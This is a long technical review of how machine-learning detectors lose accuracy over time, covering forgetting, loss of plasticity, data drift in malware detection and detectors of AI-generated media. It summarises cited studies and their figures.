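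The XGBoost result needs a different explanation from the neural network's, because Alam and colleagues rebuilt the trees from scratch at every update and there were no old weights to overwrite. The loss of accuracy must have come from the training data, through either the mix of examples or wrong labels. A fall in accuracy on old cases therefore does not prove catastrophic forgetting, and a method such as EWC would not have prevented this one.

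### Whether old malware still matters

A company might reasonably object that its customers face this month's malware, so a detector with an F1 score of 0.94 on current apps is good enough. If the old threats have gone, preserving accuracy on them wastes computing power.

In the EMBER data, older malware families do not always disappear before newer ones. Rahman and colleagues counted 913 families in January 2018, of which 551 appeared again in February, along with 425 new ones. The ranking of the most common families kept changing, but Emotet was among the top ten in 11 of the twelve months, Fareit in eight and Zusy in seven. A detector that trains on only the latest month can forget a family during a quiet period and then need to detect it again soon afterwards. He and colleagues add that malware authors reuse old code, so old examples can help with detecting new variants.

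This evidence is strongest for gaps of a few months and much weaker for malware from four years earlier, where the measured forgetting was worst. The main argument for still detecting that older malware is that attackers might reuse it once a detector has forgotten it, which is called a retrograde attack. Rahman and colleagues present this as a threat to plan for but don't estimate how common it is. An attacker would need to know, or find out by trial, what a particular detector had forgotten, but trying a few old files takes little effort.

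A detection model also needs to remember harmless software, because people keep using old programs for years. Rahman and colleagues found that a network updated only on new data also began to misclassify harmless files it had once classified correctly. Each such error is a false alarm on a program the customer may run every day.

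## Loss of the ability to learn after many updates

Replaying all the old examples at every update largely protects a detector from catastrophic forgetting, but it can still end up less accurate than a new one trained from scratch on the same examples. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, because long training on earlier data has left the network less able to learn from later data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms, one in which the network can no longer fit its new training examples and one in which it fits them but does worse on cases it has not seen.

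### The cost of a warm start

Ash and Adams (2019) gave the first clear measurement of the second form in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained a network on a random half of an image collection until it fitted that half, then continued training it on the whole collection. They compared it with a network trained on the whole collection from fresh random weights. The table shows each network's accuracy on images that neither had trained on.

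| Model and images | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (10 classes of object) | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of object) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Both halves of the data came from the same random split, so drift played no part. Logistic regression lost almost nothing because its error has a single lowest point, which training approaches from any initial weights. A neural network can fit the same examples in many ways, and its initial weights affect which fit it reaches.

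Even a few passes through the first half of the images caused damage. In another test, the images arrived in batches of 1,000, and the network was trained on all the images so far after each batch. The gap widened as the database grew.

Ash and Adams suspect an imbalance between old and new examples. The network already fits the old images, so they produce only small corrections to its weights, while the new images produce much larger ones. A fresh network does not start with half its data already fitted. Some settings of the learning rate (the size of each training step) and batch size closed the gap, but those networks took about as long to train as fresh ones and kept little of their earlier weights.

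### Thousands of tasks in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the first form. They paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained a network with 250 passes through 1,200 images and tested it on 200 others. They kept the network's weights for the next task, except those of the output layer.

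The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear classifier, and at some learning rates it did worse. Forgetting can't explain this, because each test covered only the two classes the network had just trained on.

Their second experiment is closer to a growing reference database. A network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, with all the images of earlier classes still in its training data. It was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes until it had 40 classes, but 5% less accurate by the time it had 100. Dohare and colleagues reset the learning rate each time they added classes and used other standard techniques that Ash and Adams had left out, so unusually simple training does not fully explain the lower accuracy.

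### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues looked for the cause in an experiment that needed less compute. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits over 800 tasks, shuffling the pixels in a new way for each task. Three things changed as the network's accuracy fell.

The first was a rise in the number of inactive units. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose training lowers the constant to −5, and the weighted inputs never add up to more than 4. The unit then outputs 0 for every example. Changing its weights slightly would still give 0, so training doesn't adjust them, and the unit stops learning. At one learning rate, up to 25% of the units became inactive.

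The weights also grew. In a network that rescales the output of each layer, as many do, doubling all the weights leaves the answers unchanged but makes each training step matter less. Lyle and colleagues express this as an effective learning rate, which for plain gradient descent is

η / ‖w‖²,

where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. Doubling the weights therefore cuts the effective rate to a quarter.

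Finally, the features became less varied. Dohare and colleagues measured this with a layer's effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent signals among its outputs. If four signals contribute equally, the effective rank is 4. If one contributes 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2. The network then starts the next task with several units that supply nearly the same information, and it has to make them different again before it can use them.

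These changes only partly explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, made the loss worse without worsening any of the three measures. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, offer an explanation based on the curvature of the error, meaning how its slope changes as the weights change. They found that a network that fails to learn a new task has already lost most of the useful curvature when the task begins, which makes gradient descent ineffective.

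### Restoring the ability to learn

Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, the developer changes every weight to

λ · (old weight) + noise,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the noise is a small random number. Shrinking makes the network less confident without changing many of its answers. Take a three-layer network without constants that gives the right one of two classes a lead of 10, or a probability of 99.995%. With λ = 0.6, the lead shrinks by a factor of 0.6³ to 2.16, and the probability falls to 90%. The old example again calls for a noticeable correction, so old and new examples have a more equal influence on training. When images arrived in batches of 1,000, this setting matched the accuracy of a fresh start and took much less time. On Dohare and colleagues' growing set of classes, shrink and perturb reduced the loss but did not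 remove it.

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues introduced, changes only the least useful units. It adds these steps to ordinary training:

1. Score each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent examples.
2. At a slow, fixed rate, choose the lowest-scoring unit in a layer.
3. Give that unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that its new output does not disturb the network's answers.
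4. Protect the unit from another reset for a set number of updates, so that it has time to become useful.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, resetting about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. *Class-Incremental Learning for Honey Botanical Origin Classification with Hyperspectral Images* (Zhang and Abdulla, 2025) added the method to existing techniques for teaching a network to recognize 25 types of honey, five at a time. The addition improved most of the techniques by 1–7%.

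Resetting idle units seems to help less with the warm-start problem. In *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026), the training set grew from 10% to 100% of an image collection in ten stages, with all earlier images kept. Continual backpropagation and two similar methods did poorly, probably because they restore a network's ability to fit new training examples. A warm-started network can usually still do that but has difficulty with unseen cases.

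Regularisation limits the growth of the weights by penalising large ones. It kept a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks in the ImageNet series, but it did not close Ash and Adams' warm-start gap. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated their test, training networks on half the data and then on all of it, and found that such penalties helped most small networks but not a larger one. Directly rescaling the weights worked at least as well as the other methods at every network size.

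A periodic fresh start removes the problem completely, but the company pays for full retraining. Accuracy also drops sharply at first, although customers needn't notice if the old version stays in service until the new one is ready. Han and colleagues' own method is a partial reset. It replaces each weight matrix W with

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2),

the closest matrix whose columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. This makes the layer's signals more varied while changing the weights as little as possible, and it adds less than 1% to training time. On most of their image tests, it did as well as or better than the alternatives, with little or no drop after each reset.

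### Large language models

Making a model larger delays the loss of plasticity but may not prevent it. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* on models with 5 million to 314 million weights. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, to see how quickly it learned.

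At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, the smallest after one cycle and one with 83 million weights after seven. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a start at 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, about 9 trillion. These are extrapolations well beyond the sizes tested, but they fit an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, in which billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 7-billion-weight models showed no consistent decline by that point.

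The changes were small, at most a few per cent of the learning measure for the larger models. But three small models also lost some ability to learn when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the loss does not require sudden changes of task. The internal signs were less consistent than in Dohare and colleagues' networks. In the 12-million-weight model, for example, learning kept getting worse after the share of inactive units had stopped rising.

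A full reset also destroys the advantages of a pretrained model. When Han and colleagues continued training a 100-million-weight language model on a larger collection of text, a full reset gave worse results than no reset, even though the model had already lost some plasticity.

### Continuing large models from year to year

Two benchmarks from Apple researchers and their collaborators are the strongest evidence for continuing to train an existing model. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) trained models to match images with captions, using web data from 2014 to 2022 in seven yearly steps. One series of models started each year from the previous version and trained on new and old data together. The other started from scratch each year and trained on all the data so far. The table shows the accuracy of the final models in their largest experiment.

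| Training | Total compute (10²⁰ operations) | ImageNet | Average of 28 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued each year | 2.7 | 71.6% | 64.8% |
| Continued, with extra compute | 3.5 | 72.8% | 66.7% |
| Retrained from scratch each year | 11 | 73.3% | 65.8% |

With about a third of the compute, the continued model came within half a point on ImageNet and was slightly ahead on average.

The saving in compute comes from producing all seven versions. Garg and colleagues gave the fresh model in year t a budget of t units, so the seven fresh models used 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 units, compared with 7 for the basic continued series. The last fresh model also used 7 units, so a company that needed only the final version would save no compute by continuing, and would lose 1.7 points on ImageNet.

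On a smaller collection of Flickr photographs, models that restarted from random weights each year with only one year's budget reached 5.2% on ImageNet, while models that continued training reached 29.3%.

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test on language models with 3 billion weights, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from 2013 to 2024. The researchers kept training one model each month, spending half of the month's training on old pages and lowering the peak learning rate over time. This model used 440 billion tokens in total, while a series of seven models retrained about every two years used 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many.

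The continued model predicted text from past months about as well as the retrained series did, and it predicted text from the current month better. Its advantage on the current month is partly due to the schedule, since the latest retrained model could be almost two years old. On 22 general tests of knowledge and language, the continued model averaged 49.3%, or 50.1% without the lowered learning rate. The last retrained model averaged 50.6% after training on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continued model.

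Much of this gap may come from the continued model's early concentration on old pages rather than from a loss of plasticity. The model spent a quarter of its training on pages from a single month in 2013. When Li and colleagues trained that first month's model on all the other months at once, it scored 49.9%.

### Continuing or starting afresh

The learning rate explains part of the disagreement between these results and the earlier ones. Ash and Adams used a fixed, low learning rate in their main experiments. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained a network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and then on the full set. The warm-start gap disappeared when the learning rate was reset to its initial value for the second stage. But that stage lasted 160 passes, the length of a complete training run, so the result shows how to avoid the harm but doesn't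 show that a warm start saves time.

Garg and colleagues also got their best results by returning to the same peak learning rate every year. Li and colleagues did better with a peak one-thirtieth of the first month's, probably because their monthly rounds were short. Perhaps no rule suits every case. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026), which trains networks on a growing dataset to improve detector design, compared two kinds of warm start and found that the better one varied by task.

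The amount of repetition also differs. Ash and Adams made 350 passes through half of a small collection, which gave the network time to memorise it, whereas large models usually see each example only a few times. But repetition can't be the whole explanation. Garg and colleagues also trained for longer on ImageNet, adding the data in up to eight parts, and accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.0%.

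The large-model experiments may also have ended too early to show any loss of the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues' network was still ahead of a fresh one after eight groups of classes, and *TiC-CLIP* has only seven steps. *TiC-LM* has many more, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula predicts that a 3-billion-weight model would start to decline after about 4.5 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the continued model used.

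For a small detector, such as a network trained on EMBER's malware features, training from scratch usually takes little enough compute to be practical, and it avoids the risk. Continuing to update the existing model makes more sense when training takes a lot of compute or new labels are scarce. Ash and Adams found that a warm start often helped when the second dataset was small. This is consistent with the Android detectors that did better with a warm start when analysts labelled only 50 apps a month. A company that keeps updating its model can still occasionally train another from scratch on the same examples and compare the two. If the new model's lead grows from one comparison to the next, the updated model is probably losing plasticity.

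## Drift: when old examples stop describing new cases

A company that trains every new version of its model from scratch avoids both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, but its database still accumulates old files. If malware has changed since the company collected them, some are of little use for recognising current threats, and others lead the model to wrong answers. Whether the company should keep them depends on what has changed.

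### Three kinds of drift

Let x be a file's feature vector and y its label. Alam and colleagues distinguish three changes in their probabilities.

- Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs. For example, Android adds new functions and the makers of harmless apps start using them, so the detector receives apps unlike any in its database.
- Label shift is a change in P(y), how common each class is. Malware might rise from 10% to 20% of new apps during a large campaign, while malicious and harmless apps each look the same as before.
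- Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability that a file with given features is malicious. Suppose 90% of the apps that send text messages and hide their code are malicious. If banks begin hiding the code of apps that send confirmation texts, that share might fall to 30%.

After a covariate shift, the old labels are still right, and the company only needs labels for the new kinds of input. Label shift may not require any retraining. It changes P(y|x) too, but in a predictable way, so the company can correct the scores once it has enough new labels to estimate how common malware is. Suppose half of the training files were malicious, but only 10% of incoming files are. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1 in the training data but 1 to 9 among incoming files, so the corrected probability is 10%.

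Concept shift is the kind of drift that makes old examples misleading. An old app that sent texts and hid its code was malicious, and its label is still correct, but training on it raises the scores of the banks' new apps. New labels fix this only if they outweigh the old ones, the company removes the old examples, or it records a feature that separates the two groups. If the company changes its policy, for example to count aggressive advertising software as malware, the old labels for that software become wrong.

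Real changes usually mix all three, and Alam and colleagues note that they are hard to separate using a limited sample. Security researchers therefore tend to call all of them concept drift. Attackers cause much of it. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), they modify malware either to change what it does or to evade detection. In the monthly feeds of Windows malware from March to December 2024 that Li and Bertino (2025) used in *LFreeDA*, between 27% and 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before.

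### Why keeping everything can hurt

A simple calculation shows how correct old data can make an estimate worse. Suppose a company wants to estimate the current average number of permissions that malicious apps request. The true average moves by d each month. The company collects m examples a month, with variance s², and averages all the examples from the last w months.

Two things make this estimate wrong. Random variation contributes a squared error of s²/(mw), which shrinks as the window gets longer. The examples are also w/2 months old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true value by dw/2. The total squared error is about

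s²/(mw) + d²w²/4,

and it is smallest when

w = (2s²/(md²))^(1/3).

With s = 1, m = 100 and d = 0.02, the best window is about 3.7 months.

| Months of data used | Error from random variation | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 0.0008 | 0.0144 | 0.015 |
| 24 | 0.0004 | 0.0576 | 0.058 |

Using all 24 months gives nearly six times the error of using only the latest one. If the drift were a quarter as fast, the 24-month average would have an error of 0.004, well below that of the latest month alone. The best window also depends on how quickly data comes in. A company that collects eight times as many examples a month does best with a window half as long, which still contains four times as many examples.

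A detector is more flexible than the average used in this illustration. A model that used the date could fit a line through all 24 months and use the line's latest value as its estimate. If the drift were steady, the squared error would be about 4s²/(mw), or 0.0017, less than half that of the best window. A classifier can also learn an old malware family and a new one separately if their features differ, instead of blending them as an average does.

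Old data has limited value to a model that ignores the date, no matter how much of it there is. In the example above, an estimate from examples exactly a year old would be off by 0.24 however many there were, and 17 current examples would do about as well. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version of this result in *Time and the Value of Data*. They conclude that a company with a limited amount of recent data can beat a competitor with unlimited old data, and that adding old data to a collection can lower accuracy.

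They also measured how fast text loses its value. They trained GPT-2 language models on Reddit posts from different periods and tested how well each model predicted the next word in current posts. After about seven years, 100 MB of text was worth as much as 50 MB of current text. The experiment tested old text only on its own, so the claim that adding it can do harm rests on the theory. The rate varies by subject. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) compared Reddit's forums and found that posts from the history forum kept their value almost indefinitely.

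### Testing in time order

Many malware studies missed the effect of drift because they used cross-validation, usually splitting the files at random into ten parts. If the files span several years, the training set includes files newer than those in the test set, and probably close relatives of most test files. A detector in use has to classify new files after training only on older ones.

In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured how much this inflated published results. They evaluated two well-known detectors using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin, published with the dataset of the same name, applies a linear classifier to features such as permissions. MaMaDroid applies a random forest to patterns in the order of an app's function calls. The table shows their F1 scores.

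| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. The malicious and harmless files in each test period must come from the same dates. If the harmless apps are newer, a detector can recognise them by a function that Android added recently, without learning anything about malware. The same should hold for the training data.
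3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use, which they estimated at around 10% for Android.

Breaking the third rule alone can hide a failure. MaMaDroid, trained on data that was 90% malware with the dates kept in order, scored 0.96 on a test set with 90% malware and 0.30 on one with 10%. It caught the same share of malware both times, but the first test set contained few harmless apps to flag by mistake.

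They also recommend scoring a detector separately for each month and summarising the results as the area under time, or AUT. With f(k) for the score in month k of N,

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ (f(k) + f(k+1))/2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. This is close to a plain average of the monthly scores, and a detector that was perfect every month would have an AUT of 1.

Over 24 months, the AUT for the F1 score was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features. The best scores in the original papers would have put MaMaDroid first. Drebin did better than the neural network for the first few months, so a company that updates its model often might prefer Drebin, while one that rarely does might prefer the network.

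Retraining every month on all apps to date raised the AUT to 0.82 for Drebin and 0.68 for MaMaDroid. This recovered most of the loss, but it required labels for about 72,000 new apps over two years.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and added case studies of Windows programs and PDF files. Drift was less pronounced in the Windows and PDF studies, so the Android figures are a poor guide to how quickly other detectors go out of date.

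### Decay in newer datasets

Haque and colleagues' LAMDA dataset covers a much longer period. It has 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except for 2015, and about 37% of them are malicious. The best detector was a set of boosted trees trained on apps from 2013 and 2014. Its F1 score was 97.5% on apps from those years, 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on apps from 2018 to 2025.

Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell sharply again between 2023 and 2024. The last drop is hard to interpret because the dataset has only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025. If a detector caught all 23 and wrongly flagged just 1% of 2025's 44,640 harmless apps, its F1 score would be only 9%. Much of the late decline in F1 may therefore be due to label shift, a change in the proportion of apps that are malicious.

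The share of malware that the detector missed is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how common malware is. That share was already 50.5% in 2016 and 2017 and later averaged 64%, so most of the decline in detection happened within three years of the last training data.

On APIGraph, an older Android dataset, the same kind of detector declined less and then stabilised. Trained on apps from 2012, it scored 86.0% on apps from 2013, 66.8% on apps from 2014, and 68.2% on apps from 2015 to 2018. Methods designed to cope with drift can also score much higher on one dataset than on another. CADE, which identifies files unlike the training data so that analysts can label them, averaged an F1 score of 0.89 on APIGraph and 0.44 on LAMDA.

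Drift can be almost unnoticeable over a few months. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to the EMBER collection, with 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. Most are Windows programs, but the collection also includes Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs. A detector using boosted trees, trained on the first 52 weeks of files, caught 94.5% of the malware from the next 12 weeks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files.

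EMBER2024 concludes that its detector resists several weeks of drift. The experiment supports this but doesn't measure the decline, because there is no score for unseen files from the training year. Minnei and colleagues trained a detector on one month of older EMBER files and never updated it, and it caught only 56.6% of malware over the following months. EMBER2024's longer training period and shorter gap between training and testing probably account for much of the difference, though the models and files were also different.

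New malware families were harder to detect. Joyce and colleagues tested 2,709 files from 75 families that were absent from the training data, together with all the harmless test files. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall, was 0.899, compared with 0.997 for the full test set. The gap overstates how much harder the new families were to detect, because precision falls when malware is rare, and fewer than 1% of the files in the new-family test were malicious, compared with half in the full test set.

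### All history, a recent window or lower weights

The window calculation suggests that a detector should do better without its oldest examples. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*. They started with three detectors trained on apps from 2012 and retrained them every quarter from 2013 to 2019 on different selections of data. Each month's data contained 100 harmless apps and 10 malicious ones. They scored each detector by averaging the share of malware it caught and the share of harmless apps it correctly passed.

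| Training data | Drebin | DroidDet | MaMaDroid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All apps so far | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Last 2,000 apps | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Last 1,000 apps | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Last 100 apps | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Varied selection | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Dropping old apps made little difference as long as the window was long enough. At 110 apps a month, a window of 1,000 apps covers about nine months, and one of 100 covers less than a month. The shortest window did clearly worse, as expected from the calculation when there are too few examples. There is no evidence in the table that keeping seven years of apps did harm.

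The varied selection came from a method that groups apps by how often they call each Android function. It adds only the two most recent apps from each group it selects for labelling, which prevents thousands of near-copies from dominating the training set. The method needed labels for about 70% of new apps. Its higher average came entirely from MaMaDroid, and it did no better than training on the full history for the other two detectors.

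When they tested updates to Android detection models, both He and colleagues and Ghiani and colleagues also found that old data makes little difference to accuracy on new apps. The networks in both studies kept their earlier weights when they trained on new data alone, so they still benefited somewhat from the old examples.

Old data helps much more when the test includes old apps. Haque and colleagues updated a neural network once a year on LAMDA and averaged its F1 score over all the years in the dataset.

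| After training on | Newest year only | Newest year plus 200 old apps | All years so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 77.8% | 77.9% | 77.1% |
| 2022 | 75.9% | 77.0% | 85.0% |
| 2024 | 82.5% | 84.8% | 87.9% |
| 2025 | 72.7% | 80.6% | 88.5% |

By 2024, most of the test years were in the past, which favours the network trained on all of them. Training only on recent data can also leave a detector with almost no malicious apps to learn from. In the last row, the network updated only on 2025's apps lost ten points in a single step, probably because only 23 of those apps were malicious.

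A developer could also keep the old examples and give them less weight in training, but in the calculation above, this would be no more accurate than using the best window. If an example's weight halves every 1.3 months, the error is again about 0.004, because the average age of the data and the amount of random variation are the same.

Weighting might still help a detector, since a rare family that last appeared two years ago would keep some influence, but Molina-Coronado and colleagues didn't test this. Replaying a few old examples is a cruder version of the same idea. In Haque and colleagues' tests, replaying 200 old apps recovered half of what the network lost by training only on 2025's apps.

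These results suggest that a company that retrains a reasonably flexible model from scratch should keep its old data by default, and test on recent files whether training on only a window of the last several months works better. Saving computation is often a stronger reason to use a window, since a model trained on 1,000 apps was almost as accurate as one trained on 10,000 and took less computation to train. Retraining mattered far more than the choice of data. In Molina-Coronado and colleagues' tests, it improved the three detectors by 15% to 23% over versions that they never updated.

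### Attackers who adapt to the detector

The window calculation assumes that drift is steady and unrelated to the detector. But malware authors can look for changes that make a particular detector fail, which *TESSERACT* describes as an artificially induced worst case of drift. The Android trojan SoumniBot, for example, scrambles its manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components and from which many detectors take their features. Haque and colleagues cite it as malware that interferes with analysis.

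If attackers make their malware resemble harmless apps, they change P(y|x) for the kinds of files that the detector is most confident are harmless. Old harmless examples with those features then lower the new malware's scores. Adding more harmless files of the same kind would make this worse, unless the developers also find a feature that the attackers have not copied.

EMBER2024 includes a set of 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products detected at first. At least 30 days later, enough products flagged them for Joyce and colleagues to label them as malware. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.954 on these files and 0.997 on the ordinary test set. AUROC doesn't depend on how common malware is, so the two scores are comparable. The detector was about 15 times as likely to score a malicious file below a harmless one when the malicious file came from the initially undetected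 set.

This gap has little to do with age. The evasive files came from all 64 weeks, including the year of the training data, so many of them were no newer than the detector's training files. An up-to-date database doesn't protect a detector from malware already adapted to evade detection.

Studies disagree about whether malicious or harmless files change more. Alam and colleagues found that detectors became less confident about malware than about harmless apps, and concluded that drift mainly affects malware. Molina-Coronado and colleagues found more new patterns of function calls among harmless apps, while malware more often repeated old ones. Both findings can be right, because a new kind of harmless app may still look nothing like malware. A small change is enough to move malware across the detector's threshold, and malware writers have a reason to make one.

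Updating the detector can also prompt malware writers to change their methods. Molina-Coronado and colleagues describe a common cycle in which a new way of infecting phones appears in a few apps, spreads as other malware writers copy it, and gives way to a variation once detectors catch it. Labels for the new variant restore accuracy only until malware writers change it again. The speed of drift therefore depends partly on how well the detector works, and a window that suited last year's malware may be too long or too short for this year's.

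### When old data becomes useful again

Some drift reverses, as when a malware family that has been inactive for months starts spreading again. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) point out that individual malware samples can become obsolete quickly while their families and typical features persist, evolve and reappear. When a family returns, a company that has deleted its old examples has to collect and label new ones, and its customers are less protected until it does.

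In LAMDA, returning families outnumber new ones in every year except the first. The malicious apps from 2022 belong to 651 families, of which 490 had appeared in an earlier year and 161 were new. Li and Bertino compare each month only with the one before, so their figure of 27% to 50% new families a month may include returning ones.

Counting families overstates how useful the old data is. About 60% of 2022's malicious apps were the only known members of their families. Some may appear to be only because antivirus products named their families inconsistently, but old examples of named families may do little to help detect the rest.

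A returning family may also have changed. Only ten families appeared in every year of LAMDA from 2013 to 2024. Haque and colleagues compared these families' features from year to year. Most, such as Airpush and Plankton, stayed fairly stable, but others, including Umpay and FakeApp, changed sharply around 2017 and 2018. A 2014 example of Airpush may therefore still be useful when an Umpay example of the same age is not.

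A cutoff by date discards both. The grouping method that Molina-Coronado and colleagues tested suits this problem better because it keeps a separate short window for each kind of app. A new app displaces an old one only if the two behave alike, so examples of a family that disappears for two years stay in the database until newer examples of it arrive.

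## Detectors of AI-generated images, video and text

The release of a new image generator or language model causes sudden drift for detectors of AI-made media, because the new output may resemble nothing in their databases. But the developers of these detectors have an advantage over malware analysts. As soon as they can use the new model, they can produce thousands of examples whose labels are certain, because they made the files themselves. If adding new examples quickly can keep any detector accurate, it should work for these.

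Access to generators can still be a problem. Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, collected DALL·E 2 images from Reddit because OpenAI then offered the generator only through a website. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, excluded Anthropic's Claude models because of the company's conditions on using their output.

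### Traces in images and text

An image generator typically enlarges a small grid of numbers in several steps. Each step fills in the new points by the same rule, which can leave a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. The pattern is hard to see but stands out when software breaks the image down into waves of different frequencies. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, cite several detectors that look for such patterns and warn that later image processing can remove them.

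The traces a generator leaves depend on how it works. Many older generators were GANs, networks that learn by trying to fool a second network that looks for fakes. Newer ones are mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (Fontana, Diko and colleagues, 2025) notes that diffusion models often lack the grid-like traces typical of GANs. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, remove the noise from a compressed version of the image, and a network called a decoder then expands the result into pixels. Two generators with similar decoders may leave similar traces even if their pictures look very different.

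Language models leave traces in their choice of words. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the vocabularies of 23 models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½·D(P‖M) + ½·D(Q‖M),

where P and Q are the two models' word frequencies, M is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖M) is the sum of P·log₂(P/M) over all words. The result is 0 if both models use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. The further apart two models were, the less often a detector trained on one caught text from the other (the rank correlation was −0.85).

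A detector can also learn features specific to the collection it trains on. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports high accuracy when the training and test texts came from the same collection, but much lower accuracy when the subject area or the language model changed.

### Adding generators in order of release

Epstein and colleagues trained a detector on images from 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023. They added one generator at a time, in order of release, and kept all the earlier images in the training data. The final version was nearly perfect on all 14. The detector also reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on many generators it had not yet seen, including several versions of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Adding the first latent diffusion model improved detection of several later generators, which fits the idea that their decoders leave shared traces.

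The detector could have a high AUROC and still miss most fakes. Before it trained on images from the generator GLIDE, its AUROC on them was perfect, but it flagged only 15% of them. The fakes scored higher than the real images, but most were below the threshold. The developers could have corrected this without any GLIDE images by choosing the threshold that wrongly flags, say, 1% of real images. But the detector also did relatively poorly on Adobe Firefly after training on the other 13 generators, and Epstein and colleagues conclude that Firefly differs significantly from them.

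Li, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A Continual Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, tested what happens when developers can't keep all the old images. They trained a network on seven sources of fakes in turn, though not in order of release. When they updated it on each new source alone, its average accuracy was 60.3%, lower than the 66.7% of a version they never updated. The best method for this network, which combined distillation with 1,500 stored images, reached 92.0%, compared with 95.2% for training on everything at once. With 12 sources, the gap between the best method and training on everything at once was about four points.

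*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test in order of release. It divided 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 into nine groups of four, trained detectors on each group together with all earlier ones, and tested them on the next. The two best networks averaged 84% and 85% accuracy on the next group, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.92. Results improved more steadily when the tests also included earlier generators. Freezing the first network's pretrained encoder lowered its accuracy on the next group from 84% to 79%, so the original features did not capture all the useful traces.

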